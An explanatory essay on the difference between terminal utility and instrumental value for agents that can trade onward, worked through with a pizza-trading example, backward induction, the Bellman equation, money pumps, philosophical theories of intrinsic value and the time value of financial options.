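# Instrumental and terminal value in agents that trade options onward

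## Terminal utility, instrumental value and the trading problem

An agent that can trade may want a good for its own sake or for what it can get in exchange. Money is a familiar example of the second, since hardly anyone has a use for banknotes except to spend them. The same distinction applies whenever a choice made now changes the choices available later. Decision theorists therefore separate the utility of ending up with a good from the value of holding it for the time being. The two can rank the same goods in opposite orders, and an agent that plans ahead acts on the value. Any argument that infers an agent's preferences from the trades it accepts therefore has to take this difference into account.

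John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give a small example. Two diners, who share the authors' first names, have to settle on one pizza between them, and either can veto a swap. There are lots of vegetarians around with sausage pizzas who want mushroom instead. John and David then have good reason to give up a pizza that they both like better than mushroom, pepperoni for instance, and take a mushroom one, because they can probably turn the mushroom into sausage, which is the favourite of both. Their utilities are:

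| Diner | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell write that neither man terminally values mushroom. This is slightly imprecise, since mushroom has a utility of 1 for David and 2 for John, and John prefers it to anchovy. This doesn't affect the example, which needs only that both men rank sausage above the pizza they give up, and that pizza above mushroom.

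An *option* is any good or state that the agent can hold and perhaps exchange. Its *terminal utility*, *u*, is how much the agent wants to end up with it, ignoring anything the option could be traded for. Its *value*, *V*, is the expected terminal utility of holding the option now and choosing optimally from then on. A *value function* gives each option its value at each time. The difference *V* − *u* is the *trade premium*. If a vegetarian is certain to come by with a sausage pizza, and no other trade is on offer, mushroom has a terminal utility of 1 for David, a value of 4 and a trade premium of 3. A *myopic* agent judges every trade by *u* alone, so it would keep the pepperoni and never get the sausage.

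### Utility belongs to outcomes

In ordinary English, the verb "want" covers both ends and means. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, notes that someone whose sister is gravely ill will speak of wanting her to live, which is an end, and of wanting to give her penicillin, which is a means. He first tries defining instrumental values as those that are desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values as those that are not. He then objects that he would not save the sister if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, even though her life is surely not just a means.

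To get round this he sets up a decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

and the system picks the action with the highest total. In the medical example the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utilities of the two actions are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, and the system gives her the drug.

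In this scheme, utility is a property of outcomes and expected utility is a property of actions. Both are real numbers, but Yudkowsky compares them to separate types in a programming language that does not allow one to be converted into the other. He uses the distinction against a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish. When presented with the case of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. She did, in the sense that the action had the highest expected utility for her, but it does not follow that her utility function was about her own feelings. Someone who sees David take the mushroom pizza and concludes that he likes mushroom makes the same mistake of inferring utility from a choice.

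The scheme has no place for instrumental value, because actions lead straight to outcomes with nothing in between. Throwing a rock to knock an apple off a branch becomes one action, the throw, followed by one outcome, the apple on the ground. The black hole stops being a puzzle for the same reason, because "sister recovers, then the Earth disappears" is one outcome with one utility. A longer plan has to be treated as one big action, which soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row make 1,024 possible plans, not counting plans that depend on what happens along the way.

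Instrumental value comes back once events can lead to other events. Suppose a state B tends to lead to C however the agent reached B. An agent that wants C can then plan only as far as B, without working out the rest each time. B has instrumental value because it leads to C, and C may itself be wanted only for what follows it. Instrumental value depends on beliefs, so if a person came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia, the drug would lose its instrumental value, but the person would want to save the sister as much as before.

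A tradable good can be confusing because it has two roles in such a network. Mushroom pizza is an outcome if the trading stops there and the diners eat it, but it is also an event on the way to other outcomes. Its utility is the utility of that first outcome, in which the diners eat it. Its value is the expected utility of holding it while offers may still come, which is the kind of expected utility that Yudkowsky gives to actions.

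### States, policies and planning backwards

A *state* describes what the agent holds at one moment and, where relevant, how much time is left and what the agent knows about future offers. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agent is always in one of a finite set of states, and treat a trade as a move from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule that specifies a choice for each state at each time. A *decision tree* is a diagram of the whole problem, with a branching point for every choice and chance event and an outcome at the end of every path.

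*Backward induction* solves such a tree from its last choices to its first. The agent works out what it would do at the end, treats those choices as fixed, and then works out what is best one step earlier. Repeating this back to the first choice yields the value function, and the Bellman equation states the link between one step and the next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that the method assumes the agent would choose rationally, and go on trusting itself to do so, even at points it could reach only by an irrational choice.

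Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a computational shortcut, to be discarded wherever the regularity behind it fails. Getting into the car is useful for driving to the shop, but not if the agent gets in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. A value function can fail in the same way when its states are too coarse. The state "inside the car" is too coarse if it omits whether the car still has a door, and "holding a mushroom pizza" is too coarse if it omits whether the last vegetarian has gone home. If the states record everything relevant to what can happen next, *V* is exact, at least relative to the agent's beliefs.

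### Money pumps and coherence arguments

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than an available alternative by its own preferences. In the classic case, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, pays a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A, so it ends up with A again and three pennies fewer. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter condition, that the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the decision problem in advance.

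*Coherence arguments* usually use money pumps to try to show that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or else choose something it considers worse. An agent that swaps a better pizza for a worse one is not necessarily being money-pumped. When David gives up pepperoni for mushroom, his utility falls from 2 to 1, but he may then reach 4 by trading with a vegetarian. If no vegetarian appears, he has only lost a gamble, whereas the victim of a money pump loses whatever happens.

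The pizza table also contains a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is slightly improved. The pair will not swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David does. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they also block each other from swapping pepperoni and anchovy in either direction. No single utility function fits this pattern, because it would have to assign mushroom and pepperoni the same utility as anchovy while assigning pepperoni a higher utility than mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell's main claim is that the two would gain from a contract that closes the gap.

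### Final, intrinsic and instrumental goods

Philosophers' terms for ends and means do not map neatly onto *u* and *V*. Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* that the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value conflates two distinctions. One is between final goods, which people value for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which they value for the sake of something else. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from another source.

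Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but amends it. A man who treasures his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither as an end nor as an instrument. She argues that valuing something as an instrument means valuing it for its effects, which is only one way of valuing it for the sake of something else. She also holds that things can have instrumental value whether or not anyone notices, as penicillin did for millennia before its discovery. People can also value something in the wrong way, as a miser does when he values money for its own sake.

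Korsgaard observes that people who want mink coats will not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if parkas give better protection against the cold. They seem to value the coat for its own sake, yet its worth depends on climate, economics and fashion, which lie outside the coat. If that is right, a final good need not be an intrinsic one, a claim that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) also discuss in *A Distinction in Value*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) adds that if a thing can be good for its own sake because it is useful, then some instrumental value is final. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, thinks that such examples fail, because if the coat is good because it is useful, and useful because something else is good, then its goodness derives from that other thing. He would rather speak of sentimental value.

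We can calculate an option's value without settling this dispute, because terminal utility, *u*, counts everything the agent values in a thing except what the agent could get in exchange for it. It includes a coat's warmth, although a philosopher would call warmth a means to comfort. It also includes a collector's delight in a rare stamp, although rarity is an extrinsic property, and the miser's love of coins. Terminal utility is thus closer to final value than to intrinsic value, and wider than either. It records only what the agent wants, whereas Korsgaard is concerned with the goodness that makes a thing worthy of choice.

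In finance, "intrinsic value" has yet another meaning. The CFA Institute's *Pricing and Valuation of Options* uses it for an option's exercise value, which is what the contract would be worth if its holder could exercise it at once. The rest of the price is time value, which reflects the chance that exercise will become more profitable later. A right to buy a share for 50 when it trades at 60 has an intrinsic value of 10. If the contract costs 13, the other 3 is time value. Time value is zero on the expiry date, as Deutsche Börse's *Intrinsic value* explains for warrants (securities that work in a similar way). Intrinsic value in this sense comes wholly from an exchange, which is nearly the reverse of what philosophers mean by the term.

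### Two forms of offer

In the pizza example, whether value and utility rank the pizzas differently depends on the form of the offers. In Wentworth and Lorell's first set-up, the diners get a few chances, say three, to swap whatever pizza they have for one with a random topping. If David is on his own, with no John to veto trades, he never has a reason to trade down, because his current pizza doesn't affect what he can get later. Someone holding the better of two pizzas can accept the first later offer that a holder of the worse one would accept. If such an offer comes, both hold the same pizza from then on. If none comes, the first still has the better pizza.

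The argument fails with two diners and a veto, because the pizza they currently hold affects which offers each will block. Suppose one offer remains, equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese. If the pair hold cheese, both will accept any offer, and John can expect (2 + 3 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. If they hold anchovy, David will block mushroom and pepperoni, and John can expect only (1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.75. A far-sighted John would therefore rather hold cheese than anchovy at that stage, although he likes anchovy better. Wentworth and Lorell's set-up avoids this problem only because, as they acknowledge, it implicitly assumes the diners are myopic while they trade.

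The other form of offer specifies both sides of the swap, such as mushroom for anchovy or sausage for mushroom. Only someone who has a mushroom pizza can accept the vegetarians' offer, so an agent's current holding determines which later trades are open to it, and even a lone diner can have a reason to swap for a pizza they like less. Suppose that John and David hold pepperoni and are offered mushroom for it, and that a vegetarian then offers sausage for mushroom with probability *p*, after which all trading ends. The value of mushroom to David is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which exceeds his 2 for pepperoni when *p* is above one third. Its value to John is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*, which exceeds his 3 for pepperoni only when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.4, David wants the swap and John vetoes it. At *p* = 0.75, both agree to it, and mushroom has a value of 3.25 for David and 3.5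 for John, with trade premiums of 2.25 and 1.5.

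## How onward trade enters an option's value

In the last example, only one offer could follow the swap of pepperoni for mushroom, so a single weighted average gave the value of mushroom. If several rounds of offers remain, David also has to account for what he would do in each of them. He can do this by backward induction.

### The recursion

Let *V*ₙ(*x*) be the value of holding option *x* with *n* rounds of trading left, before the next offer arrives. With no rounds left, the agent ends up with whatever it holds, so

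*V*₀(*x*) = *u*(*x*).

Now suppose that one round is left. Someone may offer the agent another option, *y*, in exchange for *x*. The agent compares *u*(*y*) with *u*(*x*) and keeps the better of the two. Beforehand it doesn't know which offer will come, so the value of *x* is an average over the possible offers. With two rounds left the reasoning is the same, except that the agent now compares what *x* and *y* will be worth with one round to go. For any number of rounds,

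*V*ₙ(*x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) · max{*V*ₙ₋₁(*x*), *V*ₙ₋₁(*y*)}, summed over all offers *y*.

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that someone holding *x* receives an offer of *y* in the round. A round with no offer counts as an offer of *x* itself.

The maximum is inside the sum because the agent sees each offer before answering it. Suppose David has a mushroom pizza and one round left, in which someone will offer him sausage with probability 0.3 and cheese with probability 0.7. He would take the sausage and refuse the cheese, so the mushroom is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. If he had to agree to the swap before seeing the offer, the mushroom would be worth only 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2. The round therefore adds 0.9 to the mushroom's utility of 1, and 0.7 of that comes from his being able to refuse.

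Terminal utility enters the recursion only at the last step. Wentworth makes this point in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* with a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. Each turn allows one of four moves: add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. A move that would take the number out of range does nothing, and the score depends only on the final number. If the score equals that number, then with one turn left 31 is worth 94, because the last rule turns it into 94, while 91 is worth only 93, because the best move is to add 2. A player who judged positions by their face value would choose 91 over 31 and score one point less.

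The method also saves work. In this game, four moves on each of ten turns make 1,048,576 possible sequences. Working backwards and storing each result takes 4,000 look-ups, one for each of four moves from each of 100 numbers on each of ten turns.

### David's mushroom pizza

Suppose now that David trades alone, and that in each round a vegetarian comes by with probability 0.3 and offers him sausage for mushroom. Nobody offers anything for sausage or pepperoni, so these stay at 4 and 2 however many rounds remain. Mushroom becomes sausage with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays in his hands with one round fewer to go:

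*V*ₙ(mushroom) = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × *V*ₙ₋₁(mushroom).

Starting from a utility of 1, this gives 1.9 with one round left, 2.53 with two and 2.971 with three. There is also a shorter way to the same numbers. At each step back from the end, the gap between mushroom and sausage shrinks to 0.7 of what it was. The gap is 3 when trading stops, so

*V*ₙ(mushroom) = 4 − 3(0.7)ⁿ.

The term (0.7)ⁿ is the probability that no vegetarian turns up in *n* rounds, in which case David eats the mushroom pizza and is 3 worse off than with sausage.

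Suppose he has pepperoni and someone makes him a one-off offer to swap it for mushroom. The table shows what the swap is worth to him, by the number of rounds left after it.

| Rounds left | Value of mushroom | Gain over keeping pepperoni | Chance of ending up with mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.53 | 49% |
| 3 | 2.971 | 0.971 | 34.3% |
| 5 | 3.496 | 1.496 | 16.8% |
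| 10 | 3.915 | 1.915 | 2.8% |

David should refuse with one round left and accept with two or more. If John also had a say, the same calculation with his utilities would value mushroom at 4 − 2(0.7)ⁿ with n rounds left, which is 3.02 when n is two. He rates pepperoni at 3, so he too would agree with two or more rounds left, though with two he would gain only 0.02.

### What myopia costs

A myopic David compares mushroom's value of 1 with pepperoni's value of 2 and keeps the pepperoni, no matter how many rounds remain. With one round left this is the right choice, though only by luck. Refusing the trade leaves him worse off by 0.53 on average with two rounds left, and by 0.971 with three. The loss approaches 2 as the number of rounds grows, because he could then almost certainly trade the mushroom for sausage.

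These are averages, and the myopic David sometimes does better. With three rounds left, in 65.7% of cases a David who plans ahead ends up with sausage, which is worth 2 more to him than pepperoni. In the other 34.3%, he is stuck with mushroom, which is worth 1 less than pepperoni. The myopic David gets the better dinner in those cases, and anyone who saw only one of them would think the David who planned ahead had blundered.

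Myopia makes an agent too slow to acquire goods that are useful for trading, and also too quick to give them up. If David has mushroom with three rounds left and is myopic, he accepts an offer of pepperoni because it is worth 2 to him and mushroom only 1, and he again loses 0.971.

A little foresight may not help. If David always looks just one round ahead, he values mushroom at 1.9 and turns it down every time, as the myopic David does. Looking two rounds ahead is enough to get this decision right whenever two or more rounds remain, although he would still value mushroom at 2.53 when it is worth 2.971 or more. How far ahead an agent has to look depends on the trades available, so no fixed number of rounds is enough in every case.

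### Rewards along the way

David gets nothing from a pizza until trading is over, and he does not mind waiting. Other goods are different. A house gives its owner somewhere to live until she sells it, and she may prefer a sale this year to the same sale in ten years' time. The general form of the recursion allows for both:

*V*(*s*) = max [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)], with the maximum taken over all actions *a*.

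In state *s*, the agent chooses an action *a*, gets an immediate reward *r*, and moves to a new state *s*′ with probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 in the next step is worth 9 now. These are the terms of the Bellman equation in its usual modern notation. Richard Bellman set out the theory in *Dynamic Programming* (1957), whose last chapter covers Markovian decision processes, where the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action.

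David's recursion is a special case in which γ = 1 and there is no reward until trading stops. It looks different because its average is outside the maximum. The two forms agree if the state includes the current offer, because David then chooses before chance supplies the next one.

The reasoning behind the equation is older than the book. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) sets out the principle of optimality, which is that whatever state the first decision leads to, the decisions after it must be the best ones for that state. He uses it in place of listing every possible policy and comparing the results, which he says demands far too much information, because someone who knows what to do now doesn't yet need to know what to do later. He adds that if the outcome depends on chance, it generally makes no sense to maximise the return itself, so one has to maximise some average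 of it. His first equations are for processes where only the final state counts, as it does for David.

One of Bellman's examples involves two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a delicate machine. Each time the machine is used in a mine, it either digs out a fixed share of the gold there or breaks for good. Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units of gold and Bonanza 40, and the machine takes half of what it finds, surviving Anaconda with probability 0.5 and Bonanza with probability 0.9. One use yields an average of 25 units in Anaconda and 18 in Bonanza. But if there is time for two uses, Anaconda then Bonanza yields 25 + 0.5 × 18 = 34, while Bonanza then Anaconda yields 18 + 0.9 × 25 = 40.5. The owner should start with the poorer mine because it is less likely to break the machine, which he values only for the gold it can still dig up.

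The simple rule for this problem is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, which avoids calculating the value function. But Bellman reports a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro showing that the rule fails in more complicated processes.

Discounting removes the need for a last round. Suppose David can trade indefinitely and eats the sausage as soon as he gets it, but each round of waiting reduces its value to him by a tenth, so the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of mushroom, *V*, then satisfies *V* = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.9 × *V*, which gives about 3.24. This value is now the same in every round because he always has just as much trading left. If he were perfectly patient, it would be 4. If γ were below 4/7, he would rather eat pepperoni at once. According to a comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a separate discount factor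 isn't strictly needed, since the reward for each step can depend on the time.

### The trade premium

With n rounds left, the trade premium on David's mushroom pizza is 3(1 − (0.7)ⁿ), where 3 is his gain from swapping mushroom for sausage and 1 − (0.7)ⁿ is the probability that he gets to swap. With three rounds left, mushroom is worth 2.971 to him: 1 as food and 1.971, nearly two thirds of the total, for the trades it makes possible.

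A premium can also pass from one good to another. Pepperoni has no premium once David has turned down the one-off offer. But if he knows the offer is about to come, with three rounds to follow, the pepperoni he holds is already worth 2.971, a premium of 0.971. Pepperoni gets this premium from mushroom, which gets its own from sausage. Sausage has no premium, because nobody can offer David anything he likes better.

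The premium cannot be negative if the agent can always keep what it has. In each round it chooses the better of *V*ₙ₋₁(*x*) and the value of the offer, so *V*ₙ(*x*) is at least *V*ₙ₋₁(*x*), which is at least *V*ₙ₋₂(*x*), and so on down to *u*(*x*). The result also follows because the agent could refuse every offer and get exactly *u*(*x*), and the best policy can't do worse than that. Bellman recommends a similar procedure for finding good policies in practice, which is to start with a crude one, work out what it would bring, and improve on it repeatedly. In his allocation problem the estimates then never go down. If David starts from "never trade", his first estimate is *u*, and considering further rounds of trading can't lower it.

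If a good spoils, the argument fails, because the agent can no longer keep what it had. Suppose David's mushroom pizza will be inedible, with a utility of 0, if he has not traded it by the end of the next round. Its value is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2, so the premium falls from 0.9 to 0.2. At an offer probability of 0.2, the value would be 0.8 and the premium −0.2. The premium combines what David may gain by trading with what he may lose by waiting, so it can be negative even though the pizza would be worth nothing without the chance of an offer. If he could eat the pizza straight away, he would be sure of 1 and the premium could not fall below zero. The argument therefore depends on whether some policy would certainly give him the utility that the good has now.

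An option can also be worth less than its utility if others can make an agent trade it. Suppose a restaurant has a 0.3 probability of taking back David's sausage pizza and giving him cheese instead. The sausage is then worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is 1.2 less than its utility. An agent may even agree to such an arrangement. In the contract that Wentworth and Lorell propose, John gives up his right to veto a swap of mushroom for anchovy. If one round is left and the only possible offer is anchovy, which comes with probability *q*, mushroom is worth 2 − *q* to him, although its utility to him is still 2. He would sign only if he expected to gain at least as much elsewhere. Without the contract, neither man's premium can be negative, because each can block any trade.

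### Where the value goes

Mushroom is worth 2.971 to David with three rounds left. If a vegetarian appears in the next round, he gets a sausage pizza worth 4. If none does, he still has the mushroom, but it is now worth only 2.53. On average he has

0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2.53 = 2.971,

which is what he had before. After two rounds he has sausage with probability 0.51 and a mushroom worth 1.9 with probability 0.49, and after three the probabilities are 0.657 and 0.343, with the mushroom down to 1. Both averages again come to 2.971. It is easy to suppose that value leaks away as time passes, since the mushroom in hand does lose value in every round that brings no offer. But these losses exactly balance the jumps to 4 in the rounds that do. In the first round, he has a 30% chance of gaining 1.029 and a 70% chance of losing 0.441, and each of these is worth 0.3087 on average.

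Expected value stays constant whenever the agent's beliefs are right and it plays optimally, because the Bellman equation defines each value as the average of what comes next. If there are rewards along the way, the expected sum of the rewards so far and the value of the current state stays constant, with both discounted to the starting date.

A mistake lowers this total, and later events don't restore it on average. Suppose David gets through one round without an offer and then impatiently swaps his mushroom for pepperoni. With two rounds left, he loses 2.53 − 2 = 0.53. He reaches that point with probability 0.7, so his impatience lowers his expected value at the outset by 0.371, from 2.971 to 2.6. The expected loss from any policy, however long, is the sum of the losses from its mistakes, each weighted by the probability that the agent reaches the point where it makes that mistake. The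 myopic David's entire loss comes from refusing the mushroom. If a vegetarian fails to appear, that is bad luck rather than a mistake, because David had already allowed for that possibility in the value.

### What the calculation needs

To calculate the value of mushroom, David needs to know which offers may come, how they depend on what he holds, how likely they are, and what he will do when they arrive. An error in any of these makes *V* wrong, but it leaves him worse off only if it changes a choice.

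The easiest mistake to make about the offers is to leave one out. Suppose David has overlooked a neighbour who will swap sausage for pepperoni with probability 0.2 in each round. With three rounds left, pepperoni is worth 4 − 2(0.8)³ = 2.976, slightly more than mushroom at 2.971, so he should keep it. Even if he knew everything about mushroom, he would wrongly swap because he had undervalued pepperoni. With four rounds left, he should swap after all.

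He can also be wrong about how the rounds are connected. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that vegetarians live in the street, in which case one comes by in every round, and a 70% chance that none ever will. The probability of an offer in any given round is still 0.3 as seen from the start, so David's figure is correct as far as it goes. But further rounds no longer add anything, because if the first brings no vegetarian the others won't either. Mushroom is worth 1.9 however many rounds remain, and David loses 0.1 on average by giving up pepperoni for it, when he expected to gain 0.971. (He could also learn from the first round whether to go on hoping, which becomes important once there are other trades to choose from.)

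Mistakes about the probabilities are often harmless. If David believes the chance of an offer is 0.3 and it is really 0.2, mushroom with three rounds left is worth 2.464, so the swap is still a good one. It is a bad one only if the true probability is below about 0.126. At 0.1, mushroom is worth 1.813, and he loses 0.187 by swapping. The reverse error causes a larger loss in this example. If he thinks the probability is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, he keeps the pepperoni and misses a gain of 0.971. An agent with only a rough idea of the probabilities can therefore do better by considering which side of the threshold they are likely to be on, and how much it would lose from the wrong choice on each side, than by trying to estimate them precisely.

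Agents that store values, or pick them up from others, can choose badly even when their beliefs about offers are accurate. Wentworth's example in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* is a person who values broccoli highly because someone told them it was healthy. He argues that such an agent fails to maximise its terminal utility whenever it reaches a state whose stored value is wrong. Suppose David has stored 1.5 for mushroom with two rounds left, when the correct value is 2.53. He will refuse a good swap at that point. If he uses the wrong entry to calculate the value with three rounds left, he gets 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is too low but still above 2, so he chooses correctly there. The error is smaller in earlier rounds because David may get his sausage before he reaches the faulty entry.

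An agent is more likely to take its own later choices for granted than any other part of the model, but an agent that plans carefully may not trade carefully. The diners in Wentworth and Lorell's example look ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell consider this combination realistic if, for example, a designer or evolution shapes the preferences of an agent that does not look ahead when it acts.

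Suppose that someone offers David a mushroom pizza for his pepperoni with three rounds to go. David plans ahead when he considers this offer, but he will judge any later trade by utility alone. He accepts, expecting 2.971. Before any vegetarian arrives, a stallholder offers to swap the mushroom back for pepperoni at a fee worth 0.1 to him. He accepts again, because pepperoni less the fee is worth 1.9 and the mushroom's own utility is only 1. He now has the pizza he started with and has lost the fee. The true value of mushroom to him was therefore 1.9, and he would have kept the pepperoni if he had foreseen how he would judge later trades.

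## Why an option's value changes with time and information

A mushroom pizza is worth 2.971 to David with three rounds of trading left and 1.9 with one, although he likes it just as much. Wentworth and Lorell say an instrumental value can change like this because time is running out or because the agent learns something about the offers still to come. The two often happen together, because each round that passes also shows David whether a vegetarian was there.

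### The approach of a deadline

To see the effect of time alone, suppose David knows that the chance of a sausage offer is 0.3 in every round. He then learns nothing from a round without a vegetarian, but he has one fewer chance of an offer. Although his tastes stay the same, he would rather hold mushroom than pepperoni with two rounds left (2.53 against 2), and pepperoni than mushroom with one left (2 against 1.9).

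If David holds mushroom instead of pepperoni, he gains 2 if a vegetarian comes and loses 1 if none does. Mushroom is therefore the better choice when the chance that none comes is below two thirds. That chance is 0.49 with two rounds left and 0.7 with one. Wentworth and Lorell write that the diners become increasingly desperate to get rid of their mushroom pizza as time runs out. David would pay nothing to swap mushroom for pepperoni with two rounds left, but up to 0.1 with one round left and up to 1 at the very end. He might therefore swap pepperoni for mushroom early on and swap back later, which looks circular but doesn't require any change in what he wants.

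The reversal happens because David is stuck with the mushroom if nobody comes. Suppose instead that a stallholder will swap it for pepperoni at the end for free. With no rounds left, mushroom is worth 2 instead of 1, and with *n* rounds left it is worth 4 − 2(0.7)ⁿ. The value still falls as the deadline approaches, from 3.02 with two rounds left to 2.6 with one, but it never falls below 2, so David never prefers pepperoni. If the stallholder charges a fee worth *f* to him, with *f* below 1, the value with one round left is 2.6 − 0.7*f*. His ranking with one round left then reverses only if the fee is above about 0.86, so a deadline matters most for swaps that are hard to undo.

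Mushroom loses value only when a chance to trade it goes by, not in rounds when nobody could have come. If the only vegetarian in town is away until the last round, and then comes by with probability 0.3, mushroom is worth 1.9 from the start until that round.

### News about offers

Now suppose David doesn't know how many vegetarians there are. The street is either busy, with a 0.5 chance of an offer in every round, or quiet, with a 0.1 chance, and he thinks the two are equally likely. With three rounds left, mushroom would be worth 4 − 3(0.5)³ = 3.625 on a busy street and 4 − 3(0.9)³ = 1.813 on a quiet one. Its value to him is the average, 2.72. This is less than the 2.971 it would be worth if he knew the chance was 0.3, the average of the two chances, because several vegetarians may come on a busy street and David has only one pizza to swap.

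If the first round brings no offer, David should think it less likely that the street is busy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability as

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.357.

With two rounds left, mushroom is now worth 2.17. If roadworks had closed the street for that round, David would have lost a chance to trade but learned nothing, and mushroom would be worth 2.41. The lost round therefore lowered mushroom's value by 0.31, and the bad news lowered it by another 0.24. The split depends slightly on the order. If the bad news came first, with all three rounds still to go, it would lower the value by 0.26 and the lost round would lower it by 0.29.

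Good news can raise an option's value by more than the lost time lowers it. Suppose a vegetarian comes by in the first round but swaps pizzas with somebody else. The probability of a busy street rises to 0.833, and the mushroom pizza is worth 2.97 with two rounds left, more than it was with three.

If a shopkeeper told David with three rounds left whether the street was busy, the value of mushroom would go to 3.625 or 1.813 with equal probability, which still averages 2.72. But the information is useful to him if he still has a choice to make. Suppose he has pepperoni, worth 2, and someone offers him mushroom for it. Without the information, he swaps and expects 2.72. If he can ask the shopkeeper first, he swaps only if the street is busy and otherwise keeps his pepperoni, so he expects (3.625 + 2)/2 = 2.81. The information is therefore worth 0.09 to him.

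### When the value does not change

An option's value is *stationary*, meaning it does not depend on the date, if there is no deadline and nothing to learn. For example, David could trade indefinitely, with a 0.3 chance of an offer in every round and a discount factor of 0.9. Mushroom was worth 3.24 to him just before each chance of an offer, and nine tenths of that, about 2.92, when the next chance was a full round away, however long he had already waited.

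An option's value can stay constant even if trading eventually ends. Suppose David is perfectly patient, but after each round without an offer there is a 10% chance that trading ends and he has to eat his mushroom pizza. Then *V* = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (0.9 × *V* + 0.1 × 1), which gives 3.43. The value stays at 3.43 for as long as trading lasts, because David never has any reason to think the end is closer than before.

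Even without a deadline, the value of mushroom can change while David is still learning whether the street is busy or quiet. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the next offer a full round away, mushroom is worth 3.27 if the street is busy and 1.89 if it is quiet. If he considers the two equally likely, it is worth 2.58. After one round without an offer, its value falls to 2.39 because a quiet street now seems more likely, even though he has just as much trading ahead of him.

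Another way to get a fixed function is to treat the time left and the agent's beliefs as part of the state. In the example with a busy or quiet street and a deadline, let *n* be the number of rounds left and *q* the probability that David gives to a busy street. Then

*V*(mushroom, *n*, *q*) = 4 − 3[*q*(0.5)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)(0.9)ⁿ].

This formula gives 2.72 for three rounds and even odds, 2.41 for two rounds and even odds, and 2.17 for two rounds and a *q* of 0.357. Only the numbers that David puts into it change. Wentworth and Lorell do the same for time when they assign a value to "mushroom pizza at time t" instead of to mushroom pizza. Whether an option's value changes therefore depends partly on whether the state includes time and beliefs. The disadvantage of including them is that David has more values to work out. With ten rounds and 100 levels of belief, he needs 1,000 values for mushroom,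 whereas a stationary problem needs only one.

### Exercise value and time value in finance

Economists have studied the same effects in financial options. A *call* is a right to buy something, such as a share, at an agreed strike price, and a *put* is a right to sell it at that price. The holder of an American option can exercise it at any time up to expiry, while the holder of a European option can exercise it only on the expiry date.

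If the stallholder will swap David's mushroom pizza for pepperoni free of charge in any round, the mushroom pizza is close to an American option. Its exercise value is 2, and any value it has above that is time value.

| Rounds left | Value of mushroom | Exercise value | Time value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.314 | 2 | 1.314 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The trade premium is larger than the time value by 1 in every row, since it starts from mushroom's own utility of 1.

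Black and Scholes (1973) point out in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* that a financial option normally loses value as it approaches expiry if the share price doesn't change. They assume, among other things, that the interest rate and the variability of the share's returns are constant and known. The option's value then depends only on the share price *x* and the date *t*, and they derive a single formula for it, *w*(*x*, *t*). The function stays fixed, and time is one of its inputs. In the formula, the time to expiry always appears multiplied by the interest rate or by the variance of the share's returns, so doubling the time left has the same effect as doubling both of these.

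David should not ask for the pepperoni early, because the time value is positive until the last round and the stallholder's offer will still be there at the end. Similarly, Robert Merton proved in *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973) that it is never best to exercise an American call early if the share pays no dividend before expiry.

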